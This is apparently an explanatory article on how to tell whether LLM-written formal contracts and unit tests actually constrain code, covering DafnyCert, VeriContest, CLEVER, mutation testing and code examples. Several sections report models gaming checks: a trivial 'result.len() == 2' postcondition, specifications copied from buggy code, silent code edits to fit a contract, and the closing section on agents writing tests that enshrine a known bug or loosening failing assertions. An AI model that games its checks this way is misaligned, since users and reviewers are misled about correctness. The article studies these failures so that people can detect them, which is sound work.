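Finding valid inputs can be harder than finding wrong programs. For example, an array of random numbers is almost never strictly increasing, so random guessing would rarely satisfy a precondition that requires this. DafnyCert recognises common preconditions and builds inputs to fit them, for example by sorting the array. This raised the share of methods with at least one usable input from 87.8% to 96.4%. The automatic search still missed 268 weak contracts, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a contract is strong. In 107 of these cases it found no permitted input, and in 145 it had inputs but no mutant that gave a different output. In the remaining 16,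 the search failed earlier because the tool could not generate inputs or mutants at all.

### What DafnyCert found in two benchmarks

Silva and colleagues applied DafnyCert to 3,910 methods. Most came from VeriEquivBench and 218 from Dafny-Synthesis, a benchmark in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 wrote Dafny solutions to simple programming exercises.

| | Strong | Weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified automatically | 515 | 3,055 | 3,570 (91.3%) |
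| Certified with help | 72 | 268 | 340 (8.7%) |
| Total | 587 | 3,323 | 3,910 |

Silva and colleagues completed four of the 340 difficult cases by hand and gave the other 336 to a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which solved all of them for an average of $0.27 each. The agent's files go through the same validator as the automatic ones, so nobody has to trust the agent. A reviewer could similarly ask a model for a second program and use Dafny to check it against the specification.

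The table does not show that 85% of model-written contracts are weak. VeriEquivBench was designed to have one strong and one weak specification per problem, so many of the contracts were meant to be weak. Silva and colleagues also excluded 2,612 methods that Dafny did not verify, which probably raised the share of weak contracts because easy contracts are easier to verify.

The disagreements with the benchmarks' own labels are more informative. VeriEquivBench labels whole files, so DafnyCert's results can be compared fairly only on the 1,534 files that contain a single method. Of the contracts in these files, the benchmark labels 359 strong, but DafnyCert's certificates show that 252 of those (70.2%) are weak. Nobody had assessed the contracts individually, and the labels only record which step produced them. A model first translated each task directly into a specification, labeled "strong",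 and then wrote verified code with a second specification, labeled "weak".

Human labels were better, but their errors were mostly in the same direction. People had labeled each Dafny-Synthesis contract by comparing it with its task, and the certificates contradict 20 of the 218 labels. In 19 of those cases, the person had marked a weak contract as strong. This pattern would be expected if people checked that each clause was true of a correct answer but didn't check whether wrong answers would also satisfy the clauses.

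### When a weak contract is good enough

A weakness certificate shows that two programs disagree, but not that either is wrong. A running example in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) illustrates the difference. It is a task from Dafny-Synthesis in which the method SharedElements should return the elements that two arrays have in common. GPT-4's contract, which has the human label "strong", requires every element of the result to be in both arrays and forbids duplicates. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the result should contain 4 and 5, but the contract also accepts [4], [5] and the empty list.

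The fix replaces "if an element is in the result, it is in both arrays" with "an element is in the result if and only if it is in both arrays". The contract then rejects [4] and the empty list, but it is still weak by the definition because it accepts both [4, 5] and [5, 4]. The task did not mention order, and Lahiri treats both as acceptable. DafnyCert could certify the repaired contract as weak by swapping two elements.

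The useful part of the certificate is therefore the pair of outputs, which a reviewer can turn into a question for the user. For example, the reviewer can ask whether the user would accept 0 where the other program returns 462, or [5, 4] instead of [4, 5]. Most users can answer such questions without reading any Dafny.

This makes the 19 disagreements with human labels harder to interpret. The human labels record whether a contract captures the task, whereas DafnyCert's record whether it allows more than one output. Silva and colleagues do not report how many of the 19 tasks, or of the 252 in VeriEquivBench, have a single right answer. Some may have several right answers that differ only in order. Eight of the weak contracts in Dafny-Synthesis were detected only with mutation types that Silva and colleagues had added to an existing tool, and nearly all of these eight depended on the two types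 that change the order of a collection.

Still, most of the 252 are probably real faults. VeriEquivBench takes its tasks from LeetCode, a site with automatically marked programming exercises. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar collection in which 61 of 1,007 problems need a special program to judge the output, as problems with several right answers do. If VeriEquivBench is comparable, permitted differences in order and the like would explain only a small part of the 252.

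In the remaining disagreement in Dafny-Synthesis, a person had marked the contract weak, but DafnyCert proved it strong. On inspection, the contract allowed exactly one output for each input, but not the output the task described. Searching for a second program with different outputs cannot detect this flaw, because every program that meets the contract produces the same outputs.

### Running the contract on right and wrong outputs

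DafnyCert needs a program that already verifies, and measures other programs against it. Three alternatives compare in this way:

| Check | What it needs | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run the postcondition on known outputs | right outputs, wrong outputs, and a postcondition that a computer can evaluate | wrong outputs that nobody tried |
| Ask the verifier about known outputs | the same outputs and a verifier | the same, and it may mistake a failed proof for a rejection |
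| Mutation score | a program that verifies | it counts harmless changes as warnings |

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) uses the approach in the first row at scale. It is a benchmark of 1,006 LeetCode and Codeforces problems in Rust, each with a Verus contract, a program that the site's judge accepted, a proof and tests. Their tool Post2Exe turns a postcondition into an ordinary Rust program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. If the postcondition is good, the program returns true for every right output and false for every wrong one.

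The right outputs come from the accepted program, and the wrong ones come from three sources. First, a language model writes five subtly broken versions of the program, and Xie and colleagues keep those that pass some of the tests but not all. Second, a standard mutation tool makes small changes to the code. Third, a script edits the right outputs directly, for example by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list. The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs.

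Post2Exe could convert 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and 60 of those accepted a wrong output. Expert review had missed all 60. One was the contract for LeetCode 34, where the program must return the first and last positions of a target value in a sorted list, or [−1, −1] if the target is absent. The contract set requirements for an index of −1 and for an index of zero or more, but not for other negative indices, so it accepted [−9, −8] for a list that contains the target. Xie and colleagues repaired it by requiring each index to be −1 or non-negative. An ordinary bug would hardly ever produce [−9, −8], which is a reason to include unrealistic wrong outputs in the test.

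On the same problem, they found a clear case of a model writing a trivial contract for correct code. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 for the contract, the program and the proof. It wrote a correct binary search that passed every test, and Verus accepted the proof. But the only postcondition was `result.len() == 2`, which just requires the result to have two elements. Running the program could not have exposed this, because the program was correct. They discovered the weakness as soon as they checked the postcondition against wrong outputs, which it accepted.

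Xie and colleagues also asked ten models to write only contracts. GPT-5.5 got 57.2% right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 27.2%. Most of GPT-5.5's failures and almost half of Opus's were syntax errors, which a verifier would reject. When code has already verified, the more worrying failures are contracts that parse but specify the wrong behavior. Postconditions that failed the output tests, either by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a right one, made up 27.8% of Opus's failures and 6.4% of GPT-5.5's. Some further failures had both a bad postcondition and a bad precondition.

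Post2Exe cannot run some postconditions, such as those that quantify over all integers or all possible sequences, because a program cannot try infinitely many cases. This affected 5.3% of LeetCode's easy problems and 18.0% of its hard ones, so the tool is least often usable where contracts are most complicated. People reviewed the 152 postconditions that it could not convert and found 13 more that were incomplete.

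Reviewers disagreed about one contract for a task that returns two counts if a solution exists and an empty list otherwise. The contract's condition was that a solution exists if the result has two entries, so an empty result always satisfied it, even when there was a solution. As with SharedElements, "if" should have been "if and only if". This mistake is common enough in these examples that a reviewer should check whether the converse of every "if" in a postcondition should also hold.

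Running contracts on outputs can also be slow. Serbanuta and colleagues at the verification company Asymptotic restated VeriContest's contracts for their own Rust verifier and used the benchmark's tests to check that none had become weaker. They could validate only 658 of the 1,007 contracts this way. Another 134 had quantifiers that the check could not enumerate, and the tests for another 169 did not finish. Most of the rest had no test suite because their problems need a special judge. The test suites for the last two accepted several answers, so the team checked every answer its restated contract allowed against the original contract.

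A test suite that treats every output except the reference answer as wrong will fail a good contract whenever several answers are right. For example, SharedElements should accept [5, 4] as well as [4, 5], but such a suite would count [5, 4] as wrong. A person without a trusted reference program also has to work out the right outputs by hand, though a few small cases are often enough to show that a contract like "result.len() == 2" is too weak.

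### Letting the verifier test the contract

Lahiri had proposed a way around unrunnable quantifiers in 2024, before Post2Exe. Instead of evaluating the postcondition, one replaces the method's body with a single test case and asks the verifier whether the contract holds. For a maximum contract that lacks the clause "m in a", it would look like this:

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
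  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
{
  assume {:axiom} a == [5, 3, 7];
  m := 8;
}
```

The "assume" would bypass the proof in a real program, but here it only sets the input. Dafny accepts the file, so the contract allows 8 as the maximum of [5, 3, 7]. The file should also verify with "m := 7" and fail with "m := 5". Lahiri scores a contract by the fraction of wrong outputs for which verification fails, using up to five wrong outputs per test. SharedElements scored 0.6 because the wrong outputs [4] and [5] both verified.

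When Dafny fails to prove that a contract accepts a wrong output, either the contract rejects that output or Dafny could not find a proof that exists. In the second case, the contract looks stronger than it is. Lahiri therefore tests wrong outputs only after Dafny has proved that the contract accepts the right ones. The two proofs differ in a single value, so if Dafny completes the first, a failure on the second probably means that the contract rejects the wrong output. He offers this as a conjecture, and it seems reasonable for small tests.

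The prototype could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in Dafny-Synthesis. Its simple parser could not read some of the rest, and for others Dafny could not prove that a correct contract accepted the right output. For most of the 64, the scores agreed with the human labels. In at least three exceptions, including SharedElements, a contract labelled strong was too weak. Another of these, for a method that should return the largest difference between any two elements, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, which is the same "at least every element" fault. In a few other cases, a good contract failed on the supposedly right output because the test was wrong, such as one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

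### Why a mutation score is only a hint

Testers have long judged test suites by counting how many mutants the tests catch. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) judges contracts the same way, using the Dafny verifier instead of tests. The tool has 40 types of mutation, some taken from tools for other languages and some based on bug fixes in Dafny projects. A mutant is "killed" if it fails to verify and "alive" if it verifies, and the mutation score is the fraction killed. DafnyCert uses MutDafny to produce its mutants.

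A live mutant may indicate a weak specification, but it may also behave exactly like the original program. In a loop that finds the maximum, changing "if a[i] > m then m := a[i]" to use ≥ doesn't affect the result, so the mutant will verify against even the best contract. Deciding whether two programs are equivalent is hard in general, so people have to inspect live mutants by hand. Amaral and colleagues generated 118,458 mutants from 794 Dafny programs, inspected 284 live ones, and found five weak specifications. That is a low yield for the effort, though it does not mean that 279 were false alarms, because several live mutants can point to the same contract.

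DafnyCert's results show that mutation scores can be misleading on difficult cases. It had a mutation score for 324 methods but could not automatically produce a certificate for them. Of these methods' contracts, 72 were strong, but 61 of those had live mutants, all of which must have been equivalent to the original program. Another 21 contracts were weak despite a perfect score. A lower threshold for "strong" would have worked much better, but Silva and colleagues could find it only by using the known strengths of the contracts. In other cases, DafnyCert avoids the problem of equivalent mutants by running them, because a mutant whose output differs from the original's cannot be equivalent to it.

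Amaral and colleagues describe IronSpec, an earlier tool that mutates the contract instead of the program. It makes the contract stricter and checks whether the program still verifies. If the program does, it guarantees more than the original contract requires, and the reviewer has to decide whether the extra guarantee matters. IronSpec found two specification faults this way in 14 Dafny methods.

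Another shortcut is to check which lines of the program the proof uses. ProofPulse, a tool by several of the people behind DafnyCert, classifies a contract as strong if proving it requires every line. On the same 3,910 methods, it classified 805 contracts as strong, but 393 of those were weak. For example, in the program that adds up absolute values, the proof of "at least every element" depends on the loop and the addition, but the contract still allows the wrong answer.

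### When verified programs fail their tests

Tests hidden from the model give indirect evidence about contracts. *Verified but Vacuous* reports such tests for VCG, the pipeline that writes and verifies Dafny before translating it. For two sets of Rust problems, Vempaty and colleagues counted a program only if every component verified and had a postcondition that named something in the specification file.

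| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

An easy contract is an obvious possible cause of these 353 failures, but there are others. The proof is about the Dafny program, while the tests run a Rust translation of it. The translator may have a bug, or the code that passes test inputs to the program may convert them wrongly. The components may each meet their contracts but fail to work together correctly. A program can also be correct but too slow, or the test's expected answer may be wrong, as with Lahiri's cube of 5. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities but do not say how many failures each one explains.

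When a program fails a test, a reviewer can often narrow down the cause by checking the test's input and the program's actual output against the overall contract. If both satisfy the contract and the test is right, the contract allows a wrong answer. If the input violates the precondition, the contract leaves out a case that the user needed. If the output violates the postcondition, the running program did something that the proof rules out, which suggests a problem in the translation or the test setup. This works only for wrong answers, because a program that times out has no output to check.

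Passing the tests is not evidence of a good contract either, as the binary search with "result.len() == 2" showed. Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's checks to the contracts of the 1,316 fully verified VeriContest programs that passed their tests. Only 535 (40.7%) met the benchmark's full standard. That standard covers both preconditions and postconditions, so some of the rest may have had an adequate postcondition but a precondition that differed from the reference. The figure therefore does not give the share of weak postconditions.

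## Checking whether the specification was copied from the code

For the list maximum, the contract "equal to the first element" is strong but wrong. A model can arrive at it by reading a faulty body and describing what the code does instead of what the user asked for:

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m == a[0]
{
  m := a[0];
}
```

The method verifies, and the contract passes every test of strength, but none of these tests uses the requirement. DafnyCert's harness succeeds because the contract fixes the result as a[0]. For the same reason, a search for a second program that meets the contract but returns a different result finds none. Every mutant that changes the output fails to verify, so the mutation score is high.

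Running the contract on known outputs can expose the fault if someone worked out those outputs independently of the code. The right answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7, which the contract rejects. If the expected answer came from running the faulty program, it would be 5, and the contract would accept it.

Contracts copied from the code are tempting because they are easy to prove. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, give an example with a correct program. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each higher order adds all the cells that share a side with the previous shape. The program counts the cells in a rhombus of order n by returning 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote the same formula as the postcondition, which the verifier proved immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it defined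 the count step by step, as the requirement does, and the verifier could not prove that this definition agrees with the formula. Proving the second postcondition would have been better evidence that the program is correct, because code satisfies a postcondition copied from it even when its formula is wrong.

### How often models copy a bug

To measure this, Wang and colleagues took 903 wrong C programs submitted to programming contests and paired each with its requirement. They asked three models to write ACSL contracts that the Frama-C verifier could use to check each program against its requirement, without mentioning that the program was wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail.

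When a wrong program verified, the specification counted as "misled" if it followed the program's faulty behaviour, and "weak" if it was too loose to expose the bug. The experiment also ran the models on 500 correct programs. The percentages in the table are shares of all the programs in each group, including those for which the model's specification had syntax errors.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
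|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that verified | 126 (25.2%) | 73 (14.6%) | 78 (15.6%) |
| Wrong programs that verified | 33 (3.7%) | 83 (9.2%) | 69 (7.6%) |
| of which misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| of which weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Wrong programs with a faithful specification | 235 (26.0%) | 222 (24.6%) | 219 (24.3%) |

With GPT-5.5, correct programs verified about seven times as often as wrong ones, so a successful proof was good evidence that the program was correct. With GPT-5.4-mini, the ratio was only 1.6. Misled specifications accounted for 111 (60%) of the 185 wrong programs that verified.

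The overall rates are low partly because few programs verified at all. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 29 of the 72 wrong programs without branches or loops verified (40%), but only 4 of the 307 with nested loops did. The model also got none of the 172 correct programs with nested loops to verify. If models get better at proofs but their specifications don't match the requirement more closely, more wrong programs could verify.

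The split between misled and weak is less certain than the totals. An automatic procedure assigned the labels by running each program on up to 40 tests and checking the specification during each run. Under the published rule, an accepted specification is weak if the program rarely violates it, whether or not the program's output is correct. But a program never violates a specification that exactly copies its bug, so the rule would seem to label that specification weak. A verified program should not violate its postcondition either, so "misled" would mostly apply to specifications whose preconditions exclude some of the test inputs.

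Human labels are better evidence here, and they support the same conclusion. People classified 150 of the specifications and labelled 48 as misled and 27 as weak. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 150. They switched off the models' reasoning mode, so the rates may be worse than a user would get with it on.

The paper compares the proofs with HoarePrompt, a method in which a model works through the program, notes in English what holds at each point, and judges whether the program meets the requirement. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 14. HoarePrompt had a higher ratio than the proofs with all three models. So in this experiment, a careful informal reading was better evidence than a proof against a specification that the same model had written. The paper's own scores show an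 even wider gap, but they count a wrong program as missed whenever its specification was unfaithful, even if the verifier rejected the program.

### When the model changes the code instead

A model can also change the code to fit the specification. *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026) warns that existing tools for writing Java contracts do not check whether the model silently changed the code it was supposed to describe.

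Changing the code to fit the contract can do harm even when the change is an improvement. Suppose a user asks for a contract for the first-element method, which is already in use. The model writes the good contract for the maximum, finds that the method does not verify, and replaces the body with a working loop. The new file is correct and verifies, but the proof is about a different program, and the one people are running still has the bug. A model may also write a wrong contract for correct code and then change the code to match, so that a user who accepts the file gets a new bug.

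A reviewer can catch both by comparing the code before and after the model's edits. This is simple in Java and C, where the contracts sit inside comments, so the two versions should be identical once the comments are removed. In Dafny, contracts and proof hints are part of the program text, so it is easier to restrict where the model may write, as Silva and colleagues do with their markers.

Misu and colleagues do not report how often models alter the code, and their tool does not appear to make this comparison. It does include a test called Spec-Harness, which, like Lahiri's check, replaces the method's body with a known input and output, so changing the body cannot help a contract pass. A contract fitted to altered code should reject some of the original program's outputs.

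Spec-Harness takes its expected outputs from a program known to be correct. If the program might be wrong, any bug in it also ends up in the expected outputs, and the first-element contract gets a perfect score. Misu and colleagues also rename every method to "solve" so that models have to work from the code alone. This makes sense for testing how well models understand code, but when a faulty method has no description, the name "Max" may be the only sign of what the user wanted.

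### Writing the contract without seeing the code

Hiding a function's body from a model prevents the model from copying bugs in that code into the specification. Wang and colleagues tested this on their correct programs by giving the models only the requirement and the function's signature. 9.3% of the programs verified, compared with 18.5% when the models saw both the requirement and the code, and 22.7% when they saw only the code.

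These figures are a poor test of the contracts, though, which may have been fine. Frama-C also needs loop invariants, which are facts that hold on every pass through a loop, and nobody can reliably write those for a loop they have not seen. Frama-C verified 5 of 663 attempts on programs with single-level loops.

It would be better to write the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement, freeze them, and only then show the model the code so that it can add the invariants. Wang and colleagues tried something similar with RULER, a workflow in which the model first works out the expected preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone, then writes the full specification with the code in view. Across the three models, this raised the number of wrong programs that received a faithful specification only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. With up to three rounds of repair, using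 the verifier's messages and a model as judge, the number rose to 799 (29.5%). For GPT-5.5, however, repair lowered the number from 256 to 251, and Wang and colleagues suggest that repeated revision can pull a specification towards the faulty code. RULER lets the model change the preconditions and postconditions in the second stage, so the experiment does not show how well freezing them would work.

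Another option is to write the contract before any code exists. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) did this for the detailed contracts labeled "strong" in *VeriEquivBench*. Most of them were too hard to prove, so the benchmark also has a second, incomplete contract for each task. Writing the contract first therefore protects the user only if nobody replaces it when the proof fails.

### Comparing code, contract and description

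Clover, a system that Sun, Sheng and colleagues published in 2024, checks the code, the contract and the English description against each other. It uses a model to regenerate one of them from another, and accepts the set only if the new version agrees with the original. Given the first-element contract, the model should produce a description like "returns the first element of the list", which disagrees with the original description, "returns the largest element".

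Sun and colleagues reported that Clover accepted up to 87% of correct examples and none of the deliberately wrong ones. These results are mainly of historical interest because they come from early models and a few dozen textbook programs. Zeng and colleagues object that Clover relies on language models' judgments, which they say are often wrong, but they used two of its checks on their own contracts. In one, Grok 4 rewrote the task description to match the contract, and Claude 4 judged whether the new description still meant the same as the original. In the other, a model translated the contract alone into Python, which they ran on LeetCode's tests. They also measured how often Grok 4 succeeded in translating contracts into English and found a rate of 83%, but Claude 4 judged those translations too.

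The description has to come from the user. If a model wrote it by summarising the code, all three versions can agree on returning the first element, and Clover cannot detect that the user wanted the largest.

### Proving that code and contract are equivalent

Zeng and colleagues wanted a check that needs neither a model's opinion nor a reference contract written by an expert. Their equivalence score requires two proofs. The first is ordinary verification, which shows that the code does what the contract requires. The second shows that the contract allows nothing except what the code does. For the first-element method, the second proof would look like this:

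```
method CheckMax(a: seq<int>)
  requires |a| > 0
{
  var m: int := *;
  assume {:axiom} m == a[0];
  var value := Max(a);
  assert value == m;
}
```

The star stands for an arbitrary integer, and the "assume" line restricts it to values the contract allows. The last line asserts that any such value equals the one Max returns. This assertion would fail for a weak contract.

Here the claim holds, so the faulty method and its copied contract are equivalent. Neither proof refers to the requirement, so they cannot show that the code or the contract is what the user wanted. Like DafnyCert's harness, the second proof checks whether the contract allows more than one output. Zeng and colleagues say that the score has no false positives, but a vacuous contract would also pass.

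The researchers tested several models on new problems written by Claude. GPT-5 produced equivalent code and contracts most often, but only 2.65% of the time, and these solutions often solved a simplified version of the task. The researchers therefore added a second step, which translates the contract back into English so that the user can confirm it. In the experiments, Claude 4 stood in for the user.

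The benchmark's "strong" labels, many of which DafnyCert contradicted, do not mean that a contract passed this check.

### Keeping the answer out of the specification

Copying can also go from the specification to the code. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys et al., 2026) gives an example from Verina, a Lean benchmark. The task is to count the numbers in an array that are below a threshold. The specification contains an expression that computes this count, and requires the difference between the program's result and that count to be zero. The model's program returned the same expression, which left almost nothing to prove. If the expression had mistakenly also counted numbers equal to the threshold, the program would have had the same mistake and the proof would have been just as easy.

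*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a Lean benchmark of 161 short programming problems, has a rule against specifications that give away the implementation. Its reference specifications are written by hand and "non-computable", meaning that Lean cannot evaluate them to get the answer. One problem asks whether a list reads the same in both directions and has a sum of at most w. A leaking specification states that the result is true exactly when both conditions hold. GPT-4o copied the two conditions into its program, and the proof was trivial. The repaired specification splits this statement into four implications, such as "if the list is not a palindrome, the result is false". GPT-4o then wrote a program that reverses the list and compares, and its proof failed. VeriEquivBench (Zeng and colleagues) has a similar rule that bans recursive definitions from the detailed contracts.

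The rule does not prevent all leaks. *CLEVER* defines the Fibonacci numbers through a relation that Lean cannot run, but Gloeckle and colleagues point out that the recursive program is easy to read off the relation. They instead allow specifications that leak the program, but require the program to compute the answer with loops and simple steps. A language model judges whether it does. When they added this judge, GPT-5's success rate on Verina fell from 75.1% to 51.9%. Copying from specifications explains only part of that drop, because the judge also rejects programs that copy nothing from the specification but get the answer from a library function.

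These rules make benchmarks harder to cheat on, but a specification that breaks them can still be good. Some requirements are computations, such as MD5, a standard checksum. Thakur and colleagues left out a problem about it partly because any specification of MD5 has to describe the exact calculation. A slow but obvious definition can also be an excellent specification for a fast program. A match is suspicious when a model wrote both the specification and the code and the same expression appears in each. The proof then adds very little, and the reviewer has to compare the expression with the requirement.

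### Comparing two specifications written separately

As a second safeguard, *CLEVER* requires the model to write its own specification from the task description and prove it equivalent to the hidden reference. The model must then prove its program correct against the reference, not its own specification. This should catch a bug that the model puts into both its specification and its program, as long as the reference is right.

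Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on the whole *CLEVER* benchmark and concluded that 80 of its 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. The *CLEVER* team reviewed and accepted every finding. Of the 80 specifications, 48 expressed a condition incorrectly in Lean. The most common error was requiring "P and Q" where the author meant "if P, then Q".

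Comparing specifications found these errors more reliably than proving programs correct did. In the first run, the agents wrote their specifications from the description alone. Claude proved 59 of its 161 specifications equivalent to the reference, and in 66 cases it argued that the reference was at fault. But Claude also proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed entries, much as a wrong program can verify against a contract that is too easy to satisfy.

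A reviewer can do something similar without a reference by asking a model in a fresh session to write a second specification from the request alone. If the two specifications disagree, at least one needs attention, though neither is necessarily wrong. In that first run, Claude identified its own specification as the problem in only 10 cases, and in another 22 it found both readings of the description defensible.

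Agreement is less informative. *CLEVER* asks for a proof of the following statement, where P is one specification and Q the other:

for every program f: (f meets P on all inputs) if and only if (f meets Q on all inputs)

If no program can meet P and none can meet Q, both sides are false for every f, so the statement is true even if P and Q are unrelated. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably meets each one. Neither fix helps when both specifications contain the same mistake, which also happened on a few of the flawed entries. Two models, or a model and a person, can misread a request in the same way.

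## Judging tests that a model wrote for its own code

Most generated code comes with tests rather than a proof, and the model that wrote the code often writes the tests too. Such tests can all pass on code that is wrong. Take the faulty list maximum again, this time in Python:

```python
def maximum(a):
    return a[0]
```

This function returns 5 for [5, 3, 7], yet it passes every test in the next few paragraphs.

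### How a test can pass on wrong code

A test may have no assertion, or one that always holds:

```python
def test_no_assertion():
    maximum([5, 3, 7])

def test_always_true():
    m = maximum([5, 3, 7])
    assert m == m
```

The first test fails only if the function crashes. The second checks only that an integer equals itself, which is always true. "assert m is not None" is slightly better because it catches a function that returns nothing, but it accepts any number. Checks like this are common in tests written by coding agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) sorted 8,796 assertions from such tests by what they check. Depending on the model, 15% to 20% were basic sanity checks, which test whether a value exists or has the right type.

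The expected value may come from the program's own output:

```python
def test_copied_value():
    assert maximum([5, 3, 7]) == 5
```

A test can be copied from the code's behavior, just as a contract can. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which OpenAI's agent Codex was writing tests for a geometry library. Codex noted in its reasoning that the library computed a circle's area as 2πr² instead of πr². It then wrote a test that expects 8π for a circle of radius 2, when the right answer is 4π. The task required all tests to pass and did not allow changes to the library, but the agent could have left the assertion out and reported the bug.

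Another fault involves mocks. A mock is a stand-in that a test uses in place of something slow or unpredictable, such as a database. The test proves nothing if the mock replaces the part it is supposed to check:

```python
@patch("stats.maximum", return_value=7)
def test_mocked(fake):
    assert stats.maximum([5, 3, 7]) == 7
```

Here "patch" replaces the real function in the "stats" module with one that always returns 7, so the real function never runs. This is harder to spot in a larger project, because the mock may replace a function several calls away from the one named in the test.

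Sometimes all the expected values are right, but the inputs are too simple:

```python
def test_simple_inputs():
    assert maximum([7]) == 7
    assert maximum([4, 4]) == 4
    assert maximum([9, 2]) == 9
```

In each of these lists, the first element is also the largest.

A test can also catch its own failure and ignore it. In Python, a failed assertion is an exception, so this test passes whatever the function returns:

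```python
def test_swallowed():
    try:
        assert maximum([5, 3, 7]) == 7
    except Exception:
        pass
```

Finally, a model may write a good test, see it fail, and loosen it until it passes:

```python
def test_loosened():
    # was: assert maximum([5, 3, 7]) == 7
    assert abs(maximum([5, 3, 7]) - 7) <= 2
```

Tolerances are normal for decimal arithmetic, where results can differ in the last digits. A list of integers doesn't need one, and a tolerance of 2 is just large enough for the wrong answer to pass. Pasternak and colleagues found a similar edit in tests for a river-modelling library. The agent's first test checked that the library rejected missing inputs with a clear error message. The program crashed on a subtraction instead, and the agent changed the test to pass when that crash occurred.

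A study of 675 runs of Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol found evidence in 75 of them (11.1%) that the final tests had kept a wrong expected result or a weakened assertion. The percentage is a share of runs, not of tests, and a run can produce dozens of tests.

All of these faults are in tests that the model wrote itself. Deleting a test that somebody else supplied, or making the program recognise that test's inputs, is a different problem, because the original test still shows what its author wanted.

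### Why line coverage misses easy tests

People often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Here is a correct version of the function:

```python
def maximum(a):
    m = a[0]
    for x in a[1:]:
        if x > m:
            m = x
    return m
```

Calling the function on [5, 3, 7] runs every line, so coverage is 100% whether the test asserts that the result is 7, asserts only that it is not None, or asserts nothing.

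Mutation testing can tell these tests apart. It works as it does for contracts, except that a failed test kills a mutant, rather than a failed proof. The following table shows what ten mutants of the correct function return for three lists whose largest element is 7. A test that expects 7 for one of these lists kills every mutant that returns a different number for that list.

| | Change | [5, 3, 7] | [7, 3, 5] | [3, 7, 5] |
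|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start with m = 0 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | start with the last element | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | loop over the whole list | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | loop from the third element | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | loop stops before the last element | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | x >= m instead of x > m | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | x < m instead of x > m | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | always update m | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | m = x + 1 instead of m = x | 8 | 7 | 8 |
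| 10 | return a[0] | 5 | 7 | 3 |

A test that calls the function on [5, 3, 7] without an assertion kills none of the ten mutants, because none of them crashes. Asserting that the answer is 7 kills four (5, 7, 9 and 10). Adding the second list kills three more (1, 2 and 8), and adding the third kills mutant 4. Line coverage is 100% at every step.

No test can kill mutants 3 and 6, because they behave exactly like the original. Definitions of the mutation score often exclude such equivalent mutants, as the one in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) does. With these two excluded, the three tests score 8 out of 8.

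A reviewer can also use the surviving mutants to decide what to add. *MuMuTestUp* (2026), a system that updates tests with several cooperating agents, treats a surviving mutant as a sign of missing coverage if no test runs its line, and as a sign of a weak assertion if the tests run it. This is a useful first guess, but mutant 4 is an exception. With only the first two lists, the tests run its line and their assertions are exact, but they lack a list with its largest element in the middle.

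Line coverage finds some gaps. For example, a coverage report would show that the simple inputs [7], [4, 4] and [9, 2] never reach the line "m = x". But tests can have high coverage without checking anything. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) compared coverage with mutation scores for more than 100,000 tests that 11 models wrote for Java methods. Models with higher average coverage tended to have higher mutation scores too. Among test suites from the same model, though, the correlation was typically below 0.2, so coverage is a poor guide to which suite is better.

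Mutation testing finds missing or weak assertions, but it can give a high score to a wrong one, which matters a great deal when a model tests its own code. Suppose the program under test is the faulty one that returns a[0]. A test that expects 5 for [5, 3, 7] repeats the bug, like a contract copied from the code, so it passes and gets a high mutation score. The correct test, which expects 7, fails on the original program and would have to be removed before mutation testing could begin, because mutation tools need a suite that passes on that program. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues consider mutation analysis inapplicable when the code may already contain the bug that the tests should find. They also found coverage unreliable in that setting.

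### How agents' tests compare with human tests

In their main experiment, Pasternak and colleagues took 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, removed the human-written tests, and asked three agents to write new ones. They ran the old and new tests on up to 120 mutants per project. They also replaced the function bodies with stubs that do nothing useful, and counted the tests that still passed.

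| | Claude Code (Opus 5) | Cursor (Grok 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 92.6% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 76.2% |
| Mutation score | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
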